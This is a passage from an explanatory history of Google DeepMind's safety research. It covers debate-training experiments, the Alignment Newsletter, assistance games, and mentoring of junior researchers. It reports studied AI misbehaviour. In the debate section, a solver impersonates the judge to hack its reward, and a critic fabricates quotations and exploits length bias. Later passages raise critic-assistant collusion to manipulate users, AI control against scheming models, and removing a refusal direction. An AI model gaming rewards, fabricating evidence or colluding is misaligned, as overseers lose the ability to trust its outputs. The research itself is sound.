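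More rounds of debate did not help, and stronger debaters improved the judges only slightly. In their 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues thought the arguments were quite good and the problem was that the judges were not very good at judging debates. They planned to train the judges to imitate people better and then train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues had only prompted their models to debate, so their results don't show what would happen if the models were trained to win debates.

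### AI help for human raters

For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked paid raters to fact-check 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written. An AI fact-checker with a search engine got 87.7% right, against 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. The AI was less accurate when it was less confident, so the researchers handed over to the raters only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was lowest. The raters got 71.3% of these right and the AI 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

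They then tested which parts of the fact-checker's work would help people with these hard sentences. Individual raters got 69.3% right without help and 73.3% with search results and selected quotations. No other form of help made a significant difference overall. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that people might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them a persuasive answer. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments avoided this deference but didn't help them when the AI was right.

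With evidence and majority votes, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of the gain may come from practice, because Jain and colleagues compared these ratings with unaided ratings from an earlier round, and the same people could take part in both. In a later round, unaided raters had improved so much that the combined system reached 90.3% with their ratings. Evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Shah and Farquhar wrote in 2026 that AI-generated evidence "helps a lot", but these results support that only for less practised raters.

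### Training with debate

Shah and Farquhar also wrote in July 2026 that most of the team's work on amplified oversight went into debate experiments, which it had not yet published. In August, Google DeepMind researchers published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to solve difficult mathematics problems. A weaker, frozen model judged whether each answer was right, and its judgments determined the reward. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

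| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by using a fallible judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

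The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Word limits of 150 or fewer stopped this, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, though letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

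Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and got a worse result. Accuracy rose, but their critic won by raising spurious objections. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells's starting model had nearly mastered the easier problems it was given, so the group had to limit the model's reasoning artificially. That may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

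In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate with untrained debaters on code and logic tasks. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable gain. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that a rebuttal helped their weakened judge but not their standard one.

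Debate has had a clearer effect on people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, on little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only a little above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Consultancy did not help. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, although their test found no statistical evidence of this (p = 1.0). Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

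Debaters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) argued best for positions that matched their own beliefs. This supports the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, a model would have the same advantage when arguing for a mistaken belief.

### Dividing the credit

Learning from comparisons spread further than any other part of this agenda. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, and Anthropic used it for its own assistant. The 2017 paper was joint work between OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked, and DeepMind, where Leike, Martic and Legg worked. Tom Brown listed neither affiliation. The author list doesn't show who contributed what, so neither laboratory can claim the method alone. The basic approach was older, and Christiano and colleagues credit Riad Akrour's group, which had used it in simpler settings by 2012. The joint team made it work with deep learning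 using a practical amount of human feedback.

DeepMind later drew on OpenAI's use of the method to build its chatbot Sparrow. Following OpenAI's work on summarisation, Glaese and colleagues repeatedly collected new judgements as the model improved. They noted that Sparrow's rules resembled the safety objectives of LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles, came out a few months after Sparrow. Both use written rules, but LaMDA already had similar objectives, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic got the idea from DeepMind.

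Leike and colleagues described their recursive step as a form of iterated amplification, which Christiano had proposed at OpenAI. Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he co-wrote a 2023 study of strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. That study takes a different approach to the same problem, because the weak supervisor gets no help with judging. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors to human raters, is closer to the recursive idea. Its first author, McAleese, had been one of Sparrow's four lead authors. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

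Credit for the debate experiments is just as mixed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues took the consultancy baseline from Michael's group and based their prompts on those of Akbir Khan and colleagues where they could. Carro and colleagues cite all three groups for that baseline, so the citations don't show whose version they learned from.

### Checking the judge against known answers

Most of these experiments depend on an answer that the researchers know but withhold from the agent or the judge, much like the hidden score in the gridworlds. The Atari experiments used the game's own score. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19, used the factual record. The mathematics experiment needed such an answer because, by reward alone, the solver that impersonated the judge would have looked more successful.

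A protocol that fails on questions with known answers probably can't be trusted on questions without them, but success on the first kind is less informative about the second. Kenton and colleagues point out that a persuasive but wrong argument may be much harder to spot when a question has no objective answer. The judge and the solver were also similar models from the same company, and a person overseeing a system far more capable than they are may make different kinds of mistakes than the judge model did.

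In one respect, though, the mathematics test may be harder for the judge than the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, where the judge would need to check only the disputed step. In the test, the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. That answer could be right even if the critic exposed a faulty step, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

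## Researchers from Berkeley and the Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah, whose team ran many of the recent oversight experiments, and Anca Dragan, whom Google DeepMind put in charge of AI safety and alignment in 2024, both came from the University of California, Berkeley. Before joining the laboratory, each had worked on how machines can learn what people want, so their careers mainly show what DeepMind took from elsewhere.

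### Rohin Shah

Shah began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2014, working on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to fit a description of what it should do. According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he became convinced that building safe AI was important and moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research centre led by Stuart Russell, at the start of his fourth year, which would be autumn 2017. CHAI's *Rohin Shah* lists him as a student there until 2020, and by about the end of that year he was working at DeepMind. He was head of AGI safety and alignment by December 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

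Shah had about three years of safety research experience when DeepMind hired him. He mentions in a short biography that he had also run two university groups for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

His general outlook also seems to predate his job. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, written in 2021, Shah recalled that his views had once changed wildly every couple of months but had settled soon after the spring of 2019. He still stood by what he had said in an August 2019 conversation, including his disagreement with how Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, framed AI risk. In 2025 he told Wiblin that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems would end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though the possibility was plausible enough to justify a lot of work. Memories of when views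 settled are not very reliable, but his 2019 and 2025 statements agree.

His research changed much more. As a student he looked for ways to specify good behaviour without a reward function, preferably with little human effort. In work with David Lindner and others, he started from the fact that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. If a vase is still intact after years in a busy room, people probably care about vases. Their algorithm simulated the past most likely to have led to the present state and inferred from it what people wanted. From a single snapshot of a simulated runner balancing on one leg, it learned a rough version of the balancing behaviour. Impact measures address the same problem by penalising changes to the world, whereas an agent using this method works out why the vase matters.

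At DeepMind, Shah worked on goal misgeneralisation and then on methods such as MONA, which rely on an overseer's scores. By the end of 2025 he thought his team's main difficulty had shifted from finding ideas to getting obvious ones into Gemini, where a change that improves safety can interfere with any of perhaps a hundred other requirements. He wanted more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to write a research paper about the ideal method. He probably would not have reached this view at a university. DeepMind probably changed what he works on more than what he believes about the risk, much as it had with Leike.

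### Anca Dragan

Anca Dragan was a computer science professor at Berkeley and had been a staff research scientist at Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent. When she took over at Google DeepMind in 2024, TechCrunch reported that she would divide her time between DeepMind and Berkeley. Her profile on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI lists her as director of AI safety and alignment at DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley.

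Dragan came to safety with a different worry from Legg's. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Anca Dragan*, which gives only her Berkeley post, she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI soon. She was concerned that designers had no good way to prevent negative side effects, which could be catastrophic even with narrow systems. Her research interests included learning people's preferences and allowing for their biases.

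Two people, even ones this senior, are too few to show that CHAI regularly supplied DeepMind with staff. Leike and Legg had already written a paper with Russell, but such joint work is common between large laboratories and leading universities.

### Assistance games

Researchers at Berkeley had their own formal account of how a machine should serve a person. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published it in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, and people now usually call it an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

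R(s, a_person, a_robot; θ)

Here s is the state, the two a's are the players' actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person.

In an invented example, a robot is about to bring someone a drink and thinks there is a 60% chance they want coffee and a 40% chance they want tea. The right drink earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 5, and asking loses 1.

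bring coffee: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4
ask first: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot asks, even though it gets no reward for asking questions. If it then sees the person do something that coffee drinkers do 80% of the time and tea drinkers 20% of the time, such as getting out a particular cup, the probability of coffee rises to 86%. Bringing coffee is now worth 7.9, so the robot still asks. After a second, independent clue of the same strength, the probability is 96% and bringing coffee is worth 9.4, so the robot brings it without asking.

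The same four researchers applied this reasoning to the off switch in 2017. For example, a robot's plan might be worth 10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6 if the user knows whether the plan is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep the switch working, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible agent is merely indifferent to being interrupted.

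The argument weakens if the user makes mistakes. If the user presses the wrong way with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so it beats going ahead only when e is below 0.4. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, however careful the user is. The designers therefore have to give the robot a range of possible aims that includes the true one, and a reasonably accurate model of how people reveal their aims and make mistakes. Everitt and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2019 in their "direct learner", the design that treats the user's intentions as hidden. DeepMind therefore had a design similar to the assistance game before Shah or Dragan arrived.

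It also had reward modelling, which Leike and his co-authors had already made the basis of a research agenda.

| | Reward modelling | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent maximises | The score that a trained model gives | The person's own reward, which the agent can only estimate |
| Where it learns what people want | Judgements that people make for the purpose | Anything the person does, including while the agent works |
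| When it asks a question | When the reward model scores asking highly | When the answer is worth more than the cost of asking |
| What the designers must supply | People who can judge behaviour | Possible aims, and a model of how behaviour reveals them |

Reward modelling is far easier to apply to a chatbot than an assistance game is. A company can pay people to compare answers, but an assistance game needs a list of everything a user might want, which nobody knows how to write, and its agent has to plan around how its own beliefs will change. This is probably the main reason why the later experiments use scores. In MONA the agent maximises an overseer's approval, and in the 2026 debate training it maximises a judge's verdict, with neither agent uncertain about what the overseer wants.

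Some of the aims survived. Dragan told TechCrunch that her organisation wanted models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, work with users to find out what they need, and allow for human values that differ and change. The fact-checking system of Jain and colleagues also behaves a little like the robot with the drinks, because it passes its least confident judgements to people, though its uncertainty is about facts and the robot's is about what somebody wants.

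When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah chose *AI control*, developed by the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research. In AI control, developers assume that a capable model may be working against them and limit the damage with measures such as monitoring by a weaker, trusted model. In an assistance game, by contrast, the machine already shares the person's reward. Shah's answer is weak evidence about the Berkeley ideas, because the question was about outside research and he had brought those ideas with him, but it fits the published experiments. DeepMind kept some of the goals behind assistance games but seems not to have adopted the game itself as a training method.

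### The Alignment Newsletter

While still a student, Shah had started a newsletter that made him better known than his research did. Someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah was already doing this for himself and offered to do it for everyone. He tried the format within CHAI for just under two months, then sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. This account comes from Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019).

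Each entry had a summary and usually an opinion. Shah limited the summary to what he thought the paper's authors would agree with and gave his own view in the opinion. He thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's most important feature, because authors are biased towards their own work. But he left strong criticism out of the public version and put it in a private one for CHAI. He expected that talking to the authors would improve his view of a paper about nine times in ten.

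The summaries also went into a public spreadsheet with columns for category, authors, year, summariser, summary and opinion. Shah wanted people to see the spreadsheet as the real product and the weekly email as a list of changes to it. Researchers could look up an unfamiliar paper there before deciding whether to read it. Robert Miles recorded an audio edition, and Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin.

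At first Shah tried to cover most good work in the few areas he thought relevant. He included a paper if it offered something new, with decent evidence that it was true or useful, and if alignment researchers could plausibly use it. As the field grew, he covered fewer papers and explained them at greater length. By 2021 he was choosing papers partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and he warned readers not to treat inclusion as a judgment of anyone's work.

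Richard Ngo joined Shah in writing the summaries in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks did so soon afterwards. A call for contributors in August 2019 brought in six more. That September the newsletter had eight active summarisers, a formal application process and the option of pay, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). By April 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing and the others wrote only occasionally, so the newsletter depended on Shah again. In the first year each issue had taken him about 15 hours.

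The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019, 2,443 two years later, and more than 2,600 by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of subscribers who opened a typical issue fell from just over 50% to about 39%, but the number who opened it rose from about 450 to 950. In issue 172, Shah apologised for a long gap, said he was a bit tired of writing the newsletter, and did not promise to return to a weekly schedule. Issue 173, the last, came out in July 2022.

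The newsletter probably helped spread DeepMind's ideas. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) lists issue 71 under current-reward-function optimisation as a remedy for reward tampering, and issue 79 under recursive reward modelling. Both came out while he was still at Berkeley, so he was not promoting his employer's work. After he joined DeepMind, each issue carried a notice that the views were his own. A reader commenting on the EA Forum copy of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* had already suggested in 2019 that an independent organisation should publish the newsletter, so that subscribers would not worry about "DeepMind (or whoever's) spin". Shah saw little benefit in setting one up.

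### What readers reported

Readers who commented on the 2019 retrospective were enthusiastic about the newsletter. One did not know how else to find all the relevant new papers. A second-year college student was learning the field by looking up whatever was unclear in the summaries. Another reader called the newsletter "a pretty prominent clearinghouse" for academic alignment research.

In 2021 Shah ran a survey about the newsletter and received 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 4.47 for the newsletter as a whole, 4.27 for the ordinary summaries and 3.95 for the opinions. Respondents most often said that it helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles not posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers.

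This is weak evidence of an effect on research. Less than 3% of subscribers responded, and people who like a newsletter are more likely to fill in its survey. Researchers in the field were also overrepresented among respondents. When Shah looked up 25 random subscribers in 2019, he could place only six as AI researchers sympathetic to existential risk or members of the community concerned with it. Six more were researchers with no visible interest in the subject, and he could not easily find five at all. Even a sincere report of keeping up with the field does not show that any project changed as a result. Showing that would require a researcher to name a paper they found through the newsletter and then built on.

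Shah had his own doubts about the newsletter. Not counting one colleague at CHAI, someone commented on the content only about once every three or four weeks. Readers may have been learning things they accepted at once, or he may have been telling them what they already believed. He estimated that the newsletter had taken 300 to 400 extra hours of his time in the first year, and thought there was a real chance that it was not worth it.

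He also worried about the opposite problem, that nearly everyone in the field might come to hold a belief because they had all read it in the same place. His best evidence against this was that he had repeatedly opposed Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's approach in the newsletter, and after a year that approach still seemed to him quite prevalent among researchers.

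## Interns, doctoral students and outside advising

Shah and Dragan came to DeepMind as trained researchers. Its safety groups have also trained people, but DeepMind cannot award degrees, so a doctoral thesis names a university supervisor even if a DeepMind researcher shaped much of the work. CVs, author lists and mentors' accounts show more of this advising.

### The Causal Incentives Working Group

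The best-documented case is the Causal Incentives Working Group, which produced most of the theory of agent incentives. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded it in late 2020, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Carey then worked, though Carey's CV gives 2021. They had already been working together before then. In 2019 Carey presented "The Incentives that Shape Behaviour" at a DeepMind safety seminar and at a DeepMind workshop in Iceland. He, Eric Langlois, Everitt and Legg wrote a paper of the same name, which "Agent Incentives" later replaced. Carey also lectured to doctoral students at Oxford in 2019, which may be how some later members heard of the work.

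The Causal Incentives Working Group invites anyone working on a related topic to write to Everitt and come to its meetings. Students who joined kept their university supervisors. Matt MacDermott, for example, was a doctoral student of Francesco Belardinelli's at Imperial College London, and Belardinelli co-wrote two of the papers MacDermott wrote with Everitt.

The conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) listed thirteen members of the group. Five were at Oxford, two at Imperial, and one each at University College London, King's College London, New York University and the University of Barcelona. Only Everitt and Jonathan Richens worked at Google DeepMind. Even so, Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, part of an outside survey of AI safety work, counts the group among the laboratory's own safety teams.

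The group's website lists 20 papers up to 2024. Everitt is an author of 18 of them but first author of only four, and people from outside DeepMind are first authors of more than half. Lewis Hammond and James Fox, both students at Oxford, worked with the computer scientists Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge to extend the diagrams to several agents. In the tutorial, Carey and colleagues used these multi-agent diagrams to describe the worry that, in oversight schemes such as debate, an AI system meant to criticise an assistant might instead join it in manipulating the person they both serve.

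One of the 2023 papers, on agents that forget their earlier decisions or observations, has no DeepMind author and won a best-paper award. It is stronger evidence that a research line came out of DeepMind than any of Everitt's own papers, because people at universities developed the method without him.

In the tutorial, Carey and colleagues also put impact measures to a new use, presenting them, alongside path-specific objectives, as a remedy for a recommender that manipulates its users' preferences. The impact penalty compares a user's actual preferences with those the user would have had after seeing safe content.

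### Carey's career and the internship route

Carey qualified in medicine at Monash University in Australia and earned a master's degree in bioinformatics. He then worked at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and interned at OpenAI in 2018.

Carey's CV lists eleven publications. He wrote the four earliest, from 2018 to 2020, without Everitt, and at least three of them are about AI safety. In one, he argues that an assistance game may not stop a robot from resisting correction. In another, he examines *quantilisation*, a proposed remedy for specification gaming. Instead of always taking the highest-scoring action, the agent picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions a human demonstrator would take. If 1% of the demonstrator's actions would be disastrous, an agent that picks from the best 10% will choose a disastrous action at most 10% of the time, even if all the disastrous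 actions score highly. Carey found that useful properties like this do not hold for every kind of misspecified goal.

Carey wrote the other seven publications with Everitt, and all of them use causal models or closely related diagrams. In his student profile at the University of Oxford, he says he had "long been interested" in specification gaming, obedience and the manipulation of users, and had increasingly noticed that causal models were useful for these problems. So working with Everitt probably changed his methods more than the problems he studied. DeepMind seems to have had the same effect on Leike and Shah.

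Carey's internship at DeepMind, from July to October 2022, followed from his collaboration with Everitt, with whom he had already published five papers. In 2023 they published a paper on human control. It proves that a system does no harm on average if it shuts down when told to, the person tells it to shut down whenever carrying on would be worse, and shutting down is itself harmless.

Carey finished his thesis, *Constraints on Agents in Causal Models*, in 2024 under the statistician Robin Evans. According to Evans's *Our Group*, he is now a quantitative researcher at Optiver, a trading firm. His thesis record lists Evans but not DeepMind, and the list of papers from the working group he co-founded doesn't mention that he has taken a job outside safety research.

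David Krueger interned at DeepMind with Leike as a doctoral student and co-wrote the 2018 research agenda on reward modelling. He later became a professor with students of his own. In 2020 he, Maharaj and Leike built the simulated recommender that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later used to test path-specific objectives. The reuse of that simulator is firm evidence of a continuing connection. DeepMind's influence on Krueger's students is much harder to establish, because a few months as an intern are a small part of a professor's training.

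### Nanda's scholars at MATS

MATS is a training programme that gives junior researchers a stipend, computing power and a mentor for a few months. The mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and elsewhere. In 2025 MATS listed at least five from Google DeepMind: Krakovna, David Lindner, Erik Jenner, Mary Phuong and Neel Nanda.

Nanda leads Google DeepMind's work on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Nanda (2025), in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, described how he chooses his scholars:

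1. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their own choice and send him a write-up.
2. The best 32 or so join a paid five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs.
3. About eight of them then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, where each pair writes a paper.

By then he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. MATS's *Neel Nanda* now lists about 60 scholars. Nanda reported that seven alumni were doing interpretability research at leading AI laboratories and that two led teams at the UK AI Security Institute. According to MATS, one alumnus at the institute is Joseph Bloom, its head of model transparency. Bloom also co-wrote the British replication of Anthropic's reward hacking study, which concerns a problem that other DeepMind researchers had formalised years earlier. The replication's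 design came from Anthropic, so Bloom's involvement doesn't make it a product of Nanda's mentoring.

Another alumnus, Arthur Conmy, joined Google DeepMind, where he works for Nanda. He helped add *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to the deployed versions of Gemini. He now mentors his own MATS scholars. According to MATS's page *Arthur Conmy*, he also interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with.

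The subjects that pass down this line are mostly newer than the four research lines of DeepMind's early safety groups. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists 46 publications. Five of them appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, each with a different first author:

| First author | Subject |
|---|---|
| Anna Soligo | Why narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned |
| Julian Minder | Traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activity |
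| Tim Tian Hua | Making a model that suspects a test behave as if it were in real use |
| Uzay Macar | Interpreting a model's written reasoning by resampling it |
| Jim Maar | Whether models plan ahead, for example when they write rhymes |

None of them is about side effects, causal incentives or debate. Turner's MATS stream has changed in a similar way. He developed attainable utility preservation as a student, but the results he lists for his scholars include steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity, and a method that makes it harder for a model to recover knowledge its developers have removed.

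### How the mentors supervise

Nanda thinks a supervisor mainly contributes "research taste", meaning skills such as choosing a good problem, designing an experiment that would settle it and knowing when to give up. He argues that people learn these skills slowly because the feedback is poor, but an experienced researcher can apply them quickly. That would explain how he can supervise so many people while meeting each pair for only an hour and a half a week. His scholars have told him that he is good at finding weaknesses in their work, that he can be blunt and that he expects them to work independently.

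Conmy holds a one-hour group meeting each week and often arranges extra meetings with individual scholars. He looks for people who already work fast, because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach speed. He discusses project ideas with his scholars, whereas Nanda's applicants must find a problem before they meet him.

Turner offers much more contact. He runs his stream, Team Shard, with Alex Cloud, who now works at Anthropic, and describes a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes with each scholar and a weekly team lunch. In *Team Shard*, MATS called the style "high-touch" and promised more than two hours of individual meetings a week. The figures may differ because MATS counted meetings with both mentors, or because the schedule changed between cohorts. One former scholar said Turner's calmness made it feel safe to have many ideas and to change direction. In *Apply for Alignment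 Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, Turner and Cloud quote another who learned "how to make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain".

Mentors chose these comments for pages that advertise their streams, so the comments are probably skewed towards the positive. A scholar who spent January to March 2026 in Team Shard gives a more independent account in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*. The scholar calls it a great time, but recalls that most scholars worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays, sometimes 14, and probably another 2 to 8 hours at weekends.

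Everitt's working group differed from all of these. It had no entrance test or fixed term, and its student members already had supervisors. It could therefore attract people who were halfway through a doctorate on a related subject, but it couldn't offer them a salary or full-time attention.

### Advised papers and a public course

In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar reported that the AGI Safety and Alignment Team had advised over 70 pieces of outside work in two years, and published a list of most of them. Nanda alone had supervised more than 30 MATS papers in the three years to August 2025, so his scholars probably account for a large share. The total doesn't separate weekly mentoring from comments on a draft. Advisers can also affect whom a paper cites, as Lindner may have done with the 2026 study of specification gaming in reasoning models.

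Google DeepMind also released a free course on AGI safety in 2025, as The Decoder reported. A course can reach far more people than a mentor, but its influence is much harder to trace because its students don't appear on author lists. The Causal Incentives Working Group's website recommends two courses run by other organisations to newcomers, and describes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the book that initiated the field.

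In 2024 the team's interpretability research centred on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that try to break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Attempts to use them for practical tasks mostly failed, so the team moved most of its effort to whatever method would solve a particular safety problem. Shah and Farquhar also believe this change "significantly influenced the external interpretability research ecosystem".

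Nanda's mentoring could plausibly have spread his team's doubts about sparse autoencoders to outside researchers. In his 2025 call for applicants, he wrote that he had become fairly pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models, that it was easy to waste effort on sparse autoencoders, and that he would be more excited about applications close to his own interests. Applicants therefore had a reason to take up his approach, and most of the people he has trained went on to publish. But this evidence comes from the same team as the claim, and outside researchers may also have got disappointing results from sparse autoencoders on their own. The team also still provides outsiders with sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models through its Gemma Scope 2 release.

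Independent support would require outside researchers to say that the team's results made them change course. Nanda makes a claim that others can check about one narrower result. His scholars showed that removing a single direction from an open language model's internal activity stops it from refusing harmful requests. He reports that this inspired projects at several leading laboratories, including a Meta paper on how to fix the weakness.

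### Who would have entered the field anyway

The public records linking the people in this table to the safety groups vary in strength, and some of the posts are a few years old.

| Person | Sign of descent | Source | Latest recorded post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Carey | Eight papers with Everitt; 2022 internship | Carey; Causal Incentives Working Group | Quantitative researcher, Optiver |
| Eric Langlois | Four papers with Everitt | Causal Incentives Working Group | University of Toronto, 2021 |
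| James Fox | Three papers with Everitt | Causal Incentives Working Group | Oxford, 2023 |
| Lewis Hammond | Two papers with Everitt | Causal Incentives Working Group | Oxford, 2023 |
| Matt MacDermott | Three papers with Everitt | Causal Incentives Working Group | Imperial, 2023 |
| Francis Rhys Ward | Two papers with Everitt | Causal Incentives Working Group | MATS mentor, 2025 |
| David Krueger | Internship; co-author with Leike | Author list of the 2018 agenda | University professor |
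| Arthur Conmy | MATS scholar of Nanda's | Nanda | Google DeepMind |
| Josh Engels | MATS scholar of Nanda's | Nanda | METR, 2026 |
| Joseph Bloom | MATS scholar of Nanda's | MATS | UK AI Security Institute |

Several of them had chosen the subject before they met their mentor. Carey had worked at MIRI, and MacDermott's doctorate was part of a training centre for "safe and trusted AI". Nanda says Conmy and Engels had each written several good interpretability papers before he supervised them, though he adds that they say he still helped a fair amount. Mentors may have improved or sped up the work of people like these, but probably didn't bring them into the field.

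Mentoring may have made more difference to people who were new to the field. Nanda's four most recent cohorts contained 33 people, including seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. In one cohort, five of his eight scholars had little previous experience of interpretability. By halfway through the programme, some of them had helped to explain why training a model to write faulty code can make it behave badly in general. Even these scholars had spent at least a dozen hours on an unpaid research task to get in, so they were already interested in the subject.

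Mentors also tend to list successes. Nanda describes the current jobs of nine of his 50 alumni. MATS reports that 75% of all participants before 2026, across every mentor, now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but the remaining quarter rarely appear in accounts of the programme. Evans's list of his former students is more useful here because it includes those who went to companies as well as those who stayed in research.

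A fairer test would compare the eight or so people Nanda picks in each round with the two dozen who reach the online phase and miss out. His account of one earlier round suggests that many of those who miss out continue doing research anyway. Five found other mentors in the same MATS cohort, and he helped eight to ten write papers from their sprint projects. Participants typically rate the online phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. These ratings come from people who had just competed for a place, and they cover a few weeks rather than a career.

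## Philosophers who entered alignment through DeepMind's ethics research

Most people trained by the safety groups worked on how to make a system pursue a given aim. DeepMind also employed philosophers, who asked which aim a system should have and who has the right to choose it. They entered alignment through the lab's ethics research, which began as a separate unit.

### DeepMind Ethics & Society

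DeepMind announced the unit in October 2017. It was meant to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. IBTimes UK reported that the unit had been in preparation for more than 18 months and had eight staff and six outside fellows, including Bostrom. The unit expected to grow to 25 people within a year. Its leaders were Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, and Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business. Their list of questions included privacy, the economic effects of automation, AI risk and governance. In its review of 2017, DeepMind mentioned the unit separately from its "established technical safety team".

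Some press coverage was wary. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) connected the launch with criticism of how DeepMind had used health data. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) pointed out that the new unit was not the ethics board DeepMind had been promised when Google bought it. That board had existed since early 2016, but its members and discussions were secret. The new unit named its fellows, who had only an advisory role.

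DeepMind later stopped using the name, and its ethics research carried on inside broader teams.

### Iason Gabriel's route

Gabriel had taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford and worked for the United Nations Development Programme. In 2017 he published an essay on objections to effective altruism, including the charge that it neglects equality and rights. Shah, by contrast, came to alignment after running effective altruism groups as a student.

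Gabriel took up alignment at DeepMind but kept using the methods of political theory. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he relied mainly on John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, and on debates about rights and well-being to set out what alignment requires.

### Why the choice of values can't wait

Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values in a system reliably, and a normative part, which values to encode. He doubts the *simple thesis*, his name for many engineers' assumption that they can solve the technical part first and load in whatever values people like afterwards.

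His main reason is that the way an agent is built may favour some moral theories over others. A reinforcement learner maximises total reward, much as a utilitarian maximises total welfare. It is less clear how such an agent would respect rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Engineers can constrain the optimisation, but they have to specify the constraints fully in advance, and the trained agent tends to respect them only approximately.

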